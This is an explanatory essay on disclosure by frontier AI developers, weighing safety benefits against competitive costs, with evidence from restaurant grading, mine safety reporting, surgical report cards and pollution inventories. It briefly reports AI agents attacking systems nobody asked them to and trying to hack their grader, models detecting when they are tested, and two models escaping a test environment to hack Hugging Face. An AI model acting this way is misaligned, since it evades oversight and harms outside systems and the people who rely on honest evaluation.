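# Transparency in AI development as a safety measure, and how it interacts with competition

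## What AI developers can disclose, and to whom

Transparency in AI development means that a company discloses how it builds, tests, secures and uses its AI models, either to everyone or to a narrower audience such as a regulator. It matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies hold nearly all the evidence about their own systems, such as what went into a model, what it did in testing, which safeguards failed, and whether staff already work with a successor that nobody outside the company has seen. Outsiders learn most of this only if the company tells them, though laws now compel the largest developers to publish some of it. The same companies also compete for customers, staff and investment, and their rivals would like to know much of what an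 overseer would.

### What counts as disclosure

A workable definition of transparency comes from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023), which treats it as a matter of a developer's practices and measures it by the information the developer shares about its models. The index scored ten developers against 100 yes-or-no indicators, counting only publicly available information. Confidential disclosure is also a form of transparency, since a company that opens its test records to an auditor shares information it could have withheld.

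Releasing a model's weights is different from disclosing information about the model. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Whether a company releases them doesn't determine how much it discloses about testing. In the 2023 index, BLOOMZ, the work of an open research collaboration that released both weights and data, scored zero on disclosure of both risks and safeguards. GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI kept private, scored 57 percent on risks and 60 percent on safeguards. Developers that released weights averaged 53 percent on questions about data, labour and computing resources, against 9 percent for the rest, but they had no such lead on risks and safeguards.

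Transparency in this sense is also different from interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a trained network to understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Bommasani and colleagues expressly left interpretability out. A developer could publish every document it has and still be unable to explain why its model gave a particular answer. It could also understand the model rather well and keep the findings secret.

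Companies can also label chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, distinguish between what a company tells individuals about an AI application, what it tells businesses about the risks of the system they are deploying, and what it files with the US securities regulator. A company can label its chatbot honestly and still publish nothing about how it tested the underlying model.

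### Kinds of information, documents and audiences

The ingredients of a model are its training data, its compute (the amount of calculation used for training) and the developer's methods. Test results cover what the finished model can do, including any dangerous abilities. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests and the security that protects its weights from theft. The 2023 index covered much of this information, from each model's ingredients to its distribution and use.

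But the index scored each developer on one flagship model, and some of the facts that now matter most concern unreleased models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Incidents are cases in which a model, or somebody using it, caused harm or nearly did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that was assessing their performance. Amodei adds that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Governance, the least technical item on the list, covers who in the company can stop a release and who answers for the risk.

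Several of these facts are also capability information, meaning that they show how far a developer has advanced. They include test scores, the compute used to build a model, and the existence of an unreleased model.

Developers put most of what they disclose into a few types of document. One is the safety framework, which states which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, Fortune (2025) reported that it covers the risks that a model helps with biological weapons or hacking, or improves itself and escapes human control. Because the text was public, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, could point out that the revision had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose).

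A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's tests, results and safeguards. An incident report describes something that went wrong. Anthropic's threat intelligence reports are similar to incident reports and describe how customers misuse its models. Allison-Hope and Wallace cite the September 2026 report, which includes among its cases a domestic surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. They name governments, cybersecurity teams and other AI developers as the report's intended readers.

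Different audiences can use the same disclosure in different ways. Members of the public can switch to another company or press for new laws. A regulator can investigate. An outside evaluator can check whether the company's account is true. Amodei proposes embedding such evaluators in every frontier developer, with continuing access like an employee's, to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. A competitor can copy a good safety practice, but it may also be able to copy the product.

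Allison-Hope and Wallace conclude that no single report will satisfy everyone, because a benchmark score that is useful to a researcher is unlikely to mean much to an investor. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which drafts disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have a professional interest in better-designed reports. Their point still seems right, though the audiences overlap, because anything a company tells the public also reaches its competitors.

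The form of disclosure can vary widely, as a dangerous-capability test shows. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its unreleased new model would help an untrained person make a pathogen. It sets two groups of volunteers a written planning task, gives one group the model and the other only a search engine, and has biologists grade the answers. The group with the model does so much better that the result crosses a threshold the company had already set in its safety framework.

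In a paragraph of the system card, the company tells the public that it ran such a test, that the model crossed the threshold, and that the model will go on sale with extra safeguards. The card leaves out the tasks and the answers because they would help the people whose misuse the test is meant to assess. The company can give a regulator, in confidence, the scores, the date of the test, the name of the executive who approved the release, and a list of the teams that were using the model between the test and the release.

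An outside evaluator needs less written explanation and more access to the transcripts, the grading scheme, and the model without its safeguards. With these, the evaluator can rerun the test and judge whether the company tried hard enough to bring out the ability it was testing for. Competitors can use the test design and a warning if a type of safeguard proved easy to bypass, but they have no obvious safety need for the score.

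A rival can learn from a system card that a model with a particular ability exists, and can learn it early if the company publishes the card before releasing the model. Confidential disclosure to the regulator and the evaluator avoids this, but everyone else then has to rely on their account of what they saw.

### From open publication to GPT-4

OpenAI's reasons for withholding information changed over time. When OpenAI (2015) was founded as a non-profit, it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. In its 2018 charter, it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The charter describes competition as a hazard that could lead to a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions", but does not give it as a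 reason for secrecy.

The first well-known test of this policy was GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its day. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code, for fear that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It still published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, the full model's size (1.5 billion parameters) and how it had gathered the data, by following links that Reddit users had rated highly enough. OpenAI also conceded that some other researchers could reproduce the work. Withholding could at most limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

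OpenAI then released the model in stages. It put out four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and shared the larger versions early with partners in AI and security who were studying possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the approach set off a debate and that some still recommend it. In November 2019 OpenAI released the full weights and offered the episode as a test case for developers of later models. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), called the original worry "misplaced" but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models gradually so that society can adjust to each.

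The arrangement for GPT-4, in March 2023, was nearly the reverse. OpenAI sold access to the model at once but withheld details of how it was built. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for not giving the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. One chart showed how accurately OpenAI had predicted the model's performance from much smaller ones, but its horizontal axis set GPT-4's compute equal to 1, so readers could not read off the actual amount.

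The report did include exam and benchmark scores, a frank list of weaknesses, and an extensive system card on risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, credits the report with setting a precedent for presenting test results, safety disclosures and limitations together. OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to selected third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

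Competition seems to have been OpenAI's main reason for secrecy in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said in an interview with Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*, that the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become a reason later, once models were capable enough to do serious harm. A transcript from STVP (2024), a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, contains the same distinction and describes closing off models as still part of "the competitive phase". A reader of the technical report alone could not have known this, because OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons in one sentence covering the whole list of omissions. Anyone who wanted to argue that the contents of the training data should be public, for example, could not tell which reason to argue against.

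OpenAI was more willing to talk about its safety work. Ryan Lowe, who co-led its alignment team, told Kahn that the company had spent about six months making GPT-4 safer and easier to use after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. This is some evidence that OpenAI took care, but it also let competitors work out that the company had had the underlying model for about six months before they saw it.

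In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Sutskever's successor, Pachocki (2026), published OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures across the industry was more urgent. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* for sharing the figures "at a real cost to itself".

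Outsiders used the figures within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, used results for 13 models to show that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The chart gave people who worry about the pace of AI progress a new warning sign, but it was also available to every rival laboratory.

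Disclosure of this sort may affect both how safe developers are and how they compete. Amodei hopes for a race to the top, in which developers feel pressure to match the good practices they can see at other companies. The fear is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts its safety effort because its rivals do, or might.

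## The argument that disclosure makes AI development safer

Publishing a test result doesn't by itself make a model any safer. The argument for disclosure is that it starts a sequence of events at the end of which the developer behaves differently:

1. The developer discloses facts that bear on safety.
2. The facts are accurate, and a reader can understand them.
3. Somebody in a position to act reads them.
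4. That person's reaction costs the developer something, or earns it something.
5. The developer changes what it does, and not merely what it writes.

A sequence like this can fail often even if each step usually works. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Supporters of disclosure can respond by strengthening the weak steps or by identifying ways disclosure could improve safety in fewer steps.

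### Where the chain can break

A developer may keep quiet about facts that would embarrass it. Tobacco and oil companies are the usual precedents, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, discusses both. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report says it does not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

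Requiring disclosure and protecting employees who reveal what a company left out are obvious ways to make reporting more complete, but neither helps with facts the company never collected. A company that doesn't test for a dangerous ability has nothing to report about it, and a rule that punishes bad results without requiring tests gives the company a reason not to test.

Honest developers can also be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, in which case the tests may understate the harm a model could do in use. Even readers who trust the results need something to compare them with. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who have spent decades on corporate sustainability reporting, want AI companies to adopt its practices, such as standard topics and formats, consistent methods from year to year, and a regular schedule. But better formats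 won't stop a company from misleading people. Independent studies linking smoking to lung cancer were public from the 1950s, and the tobacco industry still made the science look unsettled. The California report proposes independent verification of what companies claim.

Presumably very few customers read system cards, but Allison-Hope and Wallace observe that investors need information to allocate capital, governments to make and enforce policy, civil society groups to campaign, and researchers to plan safety work. However, the people who best understand a disclosure often have the least power over the company. For example, a researcher who spots a badly designed test can't fine the company, and a pension fund that could sell its shares may not know what the test was for.

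Intermediaries partly close this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers, so an investor can learn that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, or that Mistral came last, without reading any system cards. But the grades reflect openness as well as care. The institute attributes Anthropic's first place partly to its relatively strong transparency, and a careful but secretive company would probably score lower than it deserved. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers often prioritize public disclosure, because journalists, academics and citizens tend to notice technological harms before governments with limited resources do.

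Readers may also understand a disclosure and still do nothing that matters to the company. Many customers want the most capable model they can get, and to them a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence that it is good at writing software. Lawsuits are one way to make disclosure matter to the company. By the California report's reasoning, companies that disclose sound practices and let others verify them reduce their legal exposure, while companies with suspect practices become easier to sue. Tobacco companies agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years, but not until 1998, more than four decades after the first strong evidence of harm.

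Finally, a company can respond to criticism by editing its documents. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure without any change of substance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the website Frontier Voices. The best reply is that a public retreat is visible. Kaplan had to give a reason for Anthropic's retreat, whereas a company can drop an internal standard without anybody asking why. But this visibility helps little if nobody who hears the reason can do anything about it.

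### A published threshold and two models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for hacking ability, with safeguards attached. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so it activated the associated safeguards. Readers therefore learned both what OpenAI decided and how unsure it was about the facts behind the decision.

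The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's framework and concluded that OpenAI had skipped the framework's safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only proxies for autonomy, not a definitive test. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

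Competent outsiders read the disclosure within days and found a specific discrepancy, so the first three steps went about as well as they could. The weak point was the consequences for the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and a violation could have brought fines in the millions of dollars. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Meanwhile, OpenAI's benchmark results gave customers a reason to prefer the model to Anthropic's. OpenAI kept its practice on the disputed safeguards and clarified its wording.

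OpenAI responded differently to the next crossing, changing both its practice and its framework. On 7 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical hacking capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra, and was pausing work and slowing the model down. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger security for the company's research environments and wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that the new monitoring required about 20 percent extra computation. OpenAI was also revising the framework.

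It is hard to tell how much publishing the threshold contributed to OpenAI's new safeguards. In July, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI cited this incident alongside the evidence about Astra when it explained the safeguards. That incident would have been a good reason to tighten security even if OpenAI had never published a threshold. The public threshold probably made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as before, since outsiders could look up what a Critical finding meant.

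### Commitments and copying

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is an example of outsiders holding a company to its own published commitments. This approach is useful because critics only have to compare what the company promised with what it did, without agreeing on how much safety is enough.

The weakness of this approach is that each company writes the commitments it is held to. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low bar because companies "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly, and may change it as needed. A precise, demanding framework also gives a watchdog more possible violations to look for than a vague one does, so if enforcement were the only pressure on developers, they might well write vague frameworks. Something else has to encourage demanding ones, such as a good grade from an index, customers'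 preferences, or a legal minimum for what a framework must contain.

Copying takes fewer steps than punishing or shaming a developer, because a rival's engineers can read a published method for making models safer and use it themselves. This is most likely to work when the method takes few resources or makes the product better. A competitor that learns of OpenAI's monitoring can copy it, but also learns roughly how many resources it requires. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company on the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that its stronger security standards caused. A rival that is behind may decide to use the computation to catch up instead.

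### The race to the top

The best-known account of how good practice might spread is Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which sets out the theory that led to the founding of Anthropic. In this theory, other companies could adopt the safety techniques Anthropic published, its responsible practices would inspire talented people and push rivals to adopt similar ones, and its detailed public analyses of risk would improve society's oversight of AI. Amodei distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

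Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice. When these candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he reports, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure, and that people underestimate these effects because they are decentralised.

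The mechanism is plausible, and Amodei is in a good position to see it. But he doesn't name any practices or rivals or give any numbers, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. He also runs Anthropic, which benefits from his account. If it is right, Anthropic's market success contributes to safety, and each candidate who tells a rival why they chose Anthropic is also advertising it.

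Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but suspects that some candidates cite a practice to look like a good cultural fit, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care. The blogger Philipp Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic raised their standards, because all of them faced the same regulatory pressure. A fair test would compare how soon rivals adopted the practices that candidates mentioned with how soon they adopted equally cheap ones that nobody mentioned.

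Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This may be the most serious difficulty with the strategy. A company that follows it has to stay near the front, which gives its rivals a reason to move faster. Whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on how much extra influence the lead brings, compared with how much time everybody loses for safety work. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record validates the strategy and points to occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead.

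Mowshowitz thinks the trade is a poor one because he regards even Anthropic's "top" as woefully inadequate. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei says the effect still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If a company in second place has most of the same influence, the case for leading is weak. Amodei doesn't estimate how much weaker the effect would be.

A more basic objection is that no company should be trusted with this job. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's September essay and predates the November one, but its criticism applies to both. Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but thinks commercial ambition comes first. His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In his newsletter, Karpf (2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) goes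 further, writing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He thinks strict liability would slow the companies down if it were enforced by a government they can't win over. Without that, he argues, an outside monitor ends up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor in the Enron fraud.

"Cannot be" seems too strong. The race to the top requires only that self-interest and safety coincide in some areas, and Karpf's own article gives a reason to think they do in hiring. He notes that companies offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries, so a practice that attracts even a few recruits is worth having. But his point about the stock market listing does show the limit of this pressure. Recruits and customers can reward a company for an inexpensive safeguard, but are much less likely to reward it for giving up its market position. For decisions of that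 size, Karpf has the better argument.

Amodei now accepts much of this. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a television interview in which Amodei said that AI needed more regulation and that the heads of big technology companies should make fewer of the decisions. The November essay proposes legislation including testing, auditing and limits on the pace of development. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm. Karpf's remaining complaint is about who drafts the rules. He argues that Anthropic consistently asks for the kind of regulation that would give it an advantage over its competitors.

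### Trust but verify

Disclosure can also improve safety by informing lawmakers, and the California report emphasizes this route most. It starts from what the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". A legislature that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose useless rules, but if it waits for proof it may act too late, particularly if AI capabilities improve suddenly.

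Bommasani and colleagues propose to resolve the dilemma by first passing laws that generate evidence. Developers know the most about their own systems and already produce much of the relevant information for internal use, so publishing it adds relatively little burden. But they also have reasons to present themselves favorably, so the state should make it possible to check their claims through outside evaluators, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. After a few years of collecting this evidence, lawmakers could judge whether voluntary practices keep the risk acceptable or whether stricter rules are needed. Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means to this end and say that it is often insufficient alone.

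There is some evidence that disclosure can lead to regulation. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in a system card that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, the level it had set for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The California report, published in June, cited both statements as grounds for concern. In July, Senator Scott Wiener quoted the report's remark that the companies' "own reporting" revealed worrying jumps in capability in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, to argue for a stronger SB 53. Newsom signed the bill in September.

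Going from system card to statute took seven months, which is fast. The system cards were only part of the reason, since Wiener already wanted AI safety legislation and had sponsored an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The disclosures gave him an argument that the companies could hardly dispute, because they had supplied the facts.

The law they helped to pass was another transparency law, however, and critics doubt that the stricter rules will follow in time. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Shakeel Hashim criticized this sequence in early 2026 using Amodei's own forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive within one or two years. SB 53, a fairly light measure, passed nearly three years after the launch of ChatGPT, so Hashim saw no reason to expect binding rules in less than one. Design choices also become harder to change while evidence is being gathered,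 and the California report contains an example that supports this worry. Engineers designed the early internet's protocols for a small, trusted community, and the weaknesses persisted even after a student's program, the Morris worm of 1988, compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day.

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible", and that the evidence of AI's risks had since become undeniable. He outlined binding legislation in November. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, likewise describes SB 53 as a first step and notes that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier are now documented. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

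This is roughly the sequence that the California report envisaged, at least as far as opinion goes. But the sequence has no agreed point at which lawmakers must act on the evidence. The report recommends "a concrete plan of action" for basing decisions on what companies disclose. A legislature could write such a plan the way developers write their safety frameworks, by stating in advance which findings would trigger which rules.

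## Evidence that disclosure changes what companies do

Governments have made restaurants, mines, hospitals and chemical plants publish their safety records, and economists have studied what these businesses did next. They usually compare businesses that a disclosure rule covers with similar ones that it doesn't, before and after the rule takes effect. If safety improves only in the first group, the rule probably contributed. This comparison is hard to make for AI because there are only a few frontier developers and they face much the same pressures. The better measurements therefore come from older industries, though the results don't always favor disclosure.

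### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants post their latest health inspection grade in the window. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles County, using inspection records and confidential sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent.

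The hospital result was the most important because scores could also have risen if inspectors became more lenient once a low grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie used the admissions data to address this possibility, since leniency would raise restaurants' grades without reducing hospital admissions.

The reasoning behind the 20 percent figure combines two comparisons:

Effect of grading = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − the same change in the rest of California) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − the same change in the rest of California)

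The first bracket removes anything that affected food poisoning across the state. The second removes anything that affected digestive admissions in Los Angeles in particular, such as a change in how its hospitals admitted patients.

This became the standard example of disclosure that works. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the study came out, and that people cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the policy debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had wanted to build on the result with a randomized trial in Seattle and the surrounding county, but they found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fluctuate so much that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect. To find out why an effect had been so much easier to detect in Los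 Angeles, they reexamined that case with hospital data from 1983 to 2009 instead of 1995 to 1999.

The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California a few years before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the cards appeared. They also fell in neighbouring counties that had changed nothing about their restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties as a placebo test, they found almost the same "effect" of grading. They also found that the original regression, unlike the formula above, assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California, the effect disappeared.

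Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that admissions did fall in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but acknowledged that the difference was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. The Los Angeles rule could still have reduced illness if it also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether one county's rule could have cut illness by a fifth across the region at once.

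The critics have the stronger case, but they didn't show that grading failed. In the working paper, Ho and colleagues wrote that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even large effects, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions. So the hospital data can't show whether grading worked. The findings on scores and revenue still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. But without the hospital result, it is again unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors.

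The evidence from New York City is mildly encouraging. After the city introduced restaurant letter grades, its salmonella infection rate fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state between 2011 and 2015, compared with the previous five years, according to *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018). This study covers a longer period than the first Los Angeles study, but it also depends on the assumption that the city and the rest of the state would otherwise have followed similar trends.

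### Mines, surgeons and chemical plants

The strongest evidence that disclosure improves safety comes from US mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mining companies that file reports with the securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in those reports. Anyone could already look up the same records on the mine regulator's website, so the rule changed only where the information appeared and who was likely to see it.

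*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. Citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent in the first group relative to the second. Labour productivity also fell, by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the companies made costly changes in the mines and didn't just change their record-keeping. Share prices and mutual fund holdings also responded to the disclosures, apparently because investors had not been checking the same information on the regulator's website.

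One reason for caution is that Congress passed the rule a few months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. The mine belonged to a listed company, and other listed companies may have come under extra pressure from regulators and the public regardless of what their financial reports contained. The investors' response is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

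The main example of disclosure backfiring comes from cardiac surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that deaths in New York, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41 percent between 1989 and 1992. But surgeons can also lower their published death rates by turning away the sickest patients, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for this because it can't account for everything a surgeon sees.

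Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by following elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with states that did not. In the two states, surgeons shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall the care used more resources and outcomes became worse, especially for sicker patients. Anyone who looked only at the published death rates would have thought the policy was a success. These findings apply to the first few years, and the selection problem might have eased later as the adjustments improved.

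The US Toxics Release Inventory resembles AI disclosure in that companies do the measuring themselves. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It requires manufacturers to report how much of each listed chemical their plants release every year. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. Nationally, reported releases fell by more than 40 percent in about a decade.

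It is uncertain how much of this decline was real. Plants could estimate their releases rather than install monitors. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always coincide with similar reductions in the readings. The inventory's effect is also hard to isolate, because almost every large plant had to report, which left no natural comparison group, and Congress tightened air pollution law in the same period. The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by less than its totals suggest.

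### How AI disclosure compares

Several features seem to have helped the restaurant and mining rules. The measures were simple, and readers had the information when they were deciding where to eat or which shares to hold. Government inspectors produced at least part of the record. The surgical report cards also had a simple measure and interested readers, but surgeons could influence the measure by choosing their patients. It therefore also matters whether a company can choose what goes into its own score.

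An AI developer decides which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to try to bring them out, and often which version of a model to test. It can improve its published results by choosing easier tests, much as a surgeon could by choosing lower-risk patients, and an outsider who sees only the results may not notice.

AI also lacks a simple measure with an agreed meaning. The Future of Life Institute's safety index condenses 37 indicators into letter grades, but the seven experts who assign the grades decide for themselves how to weight the indicators. Health inspectors, by contrast, have set standards for things like refrigerator temperature. The institute also found that developers rarely define their own danger thresholds in numbers, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether a model has crossed one.

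Diners who avoid a dirty restaurant mainly protect themselves. A customer who buys access to an AI model bears only a tiny part of the risk that somebody else will use it to make a pathogen, and so has much less reason to avoid a careless developer. Investors may respond more to disclosure. A mine's shareholders don't face its dangers either, but they seem to have cared about accidents once they saw the records, presumably because accidents are expensive. How strongly AI investors would respond depends on whether developers have to pay for the harm their models do.

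AI companies get some outside inspection, but not much. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68 percent of them as internal. Developers also fund some of the outside evaluators. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal deployment, and it told the institute that outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use".

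This may soon change. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six US companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor hired by a company is in a weaker position than a government inspector, because the company can replace the auditor.

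Inspection also needs somebody to act on the findings. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 percent), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case of binding action.

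The Belfer Center study measures only responses that outsiders can trace, so companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of serious findings for which it found no response. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the outsider who found the need for it. By the study's measure, publishing adverse findings has had no demonstrated effect in most cases. The evidence for restaurant grading would also look weak if nobody had scored the kitchens again, and AI evaluation mostly lacks that step.

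### The retreat from promises to pause

Reviewers for the summer edition of the same Future of Life Institute index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds (*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, Here & Now, WBUR, July 2026).

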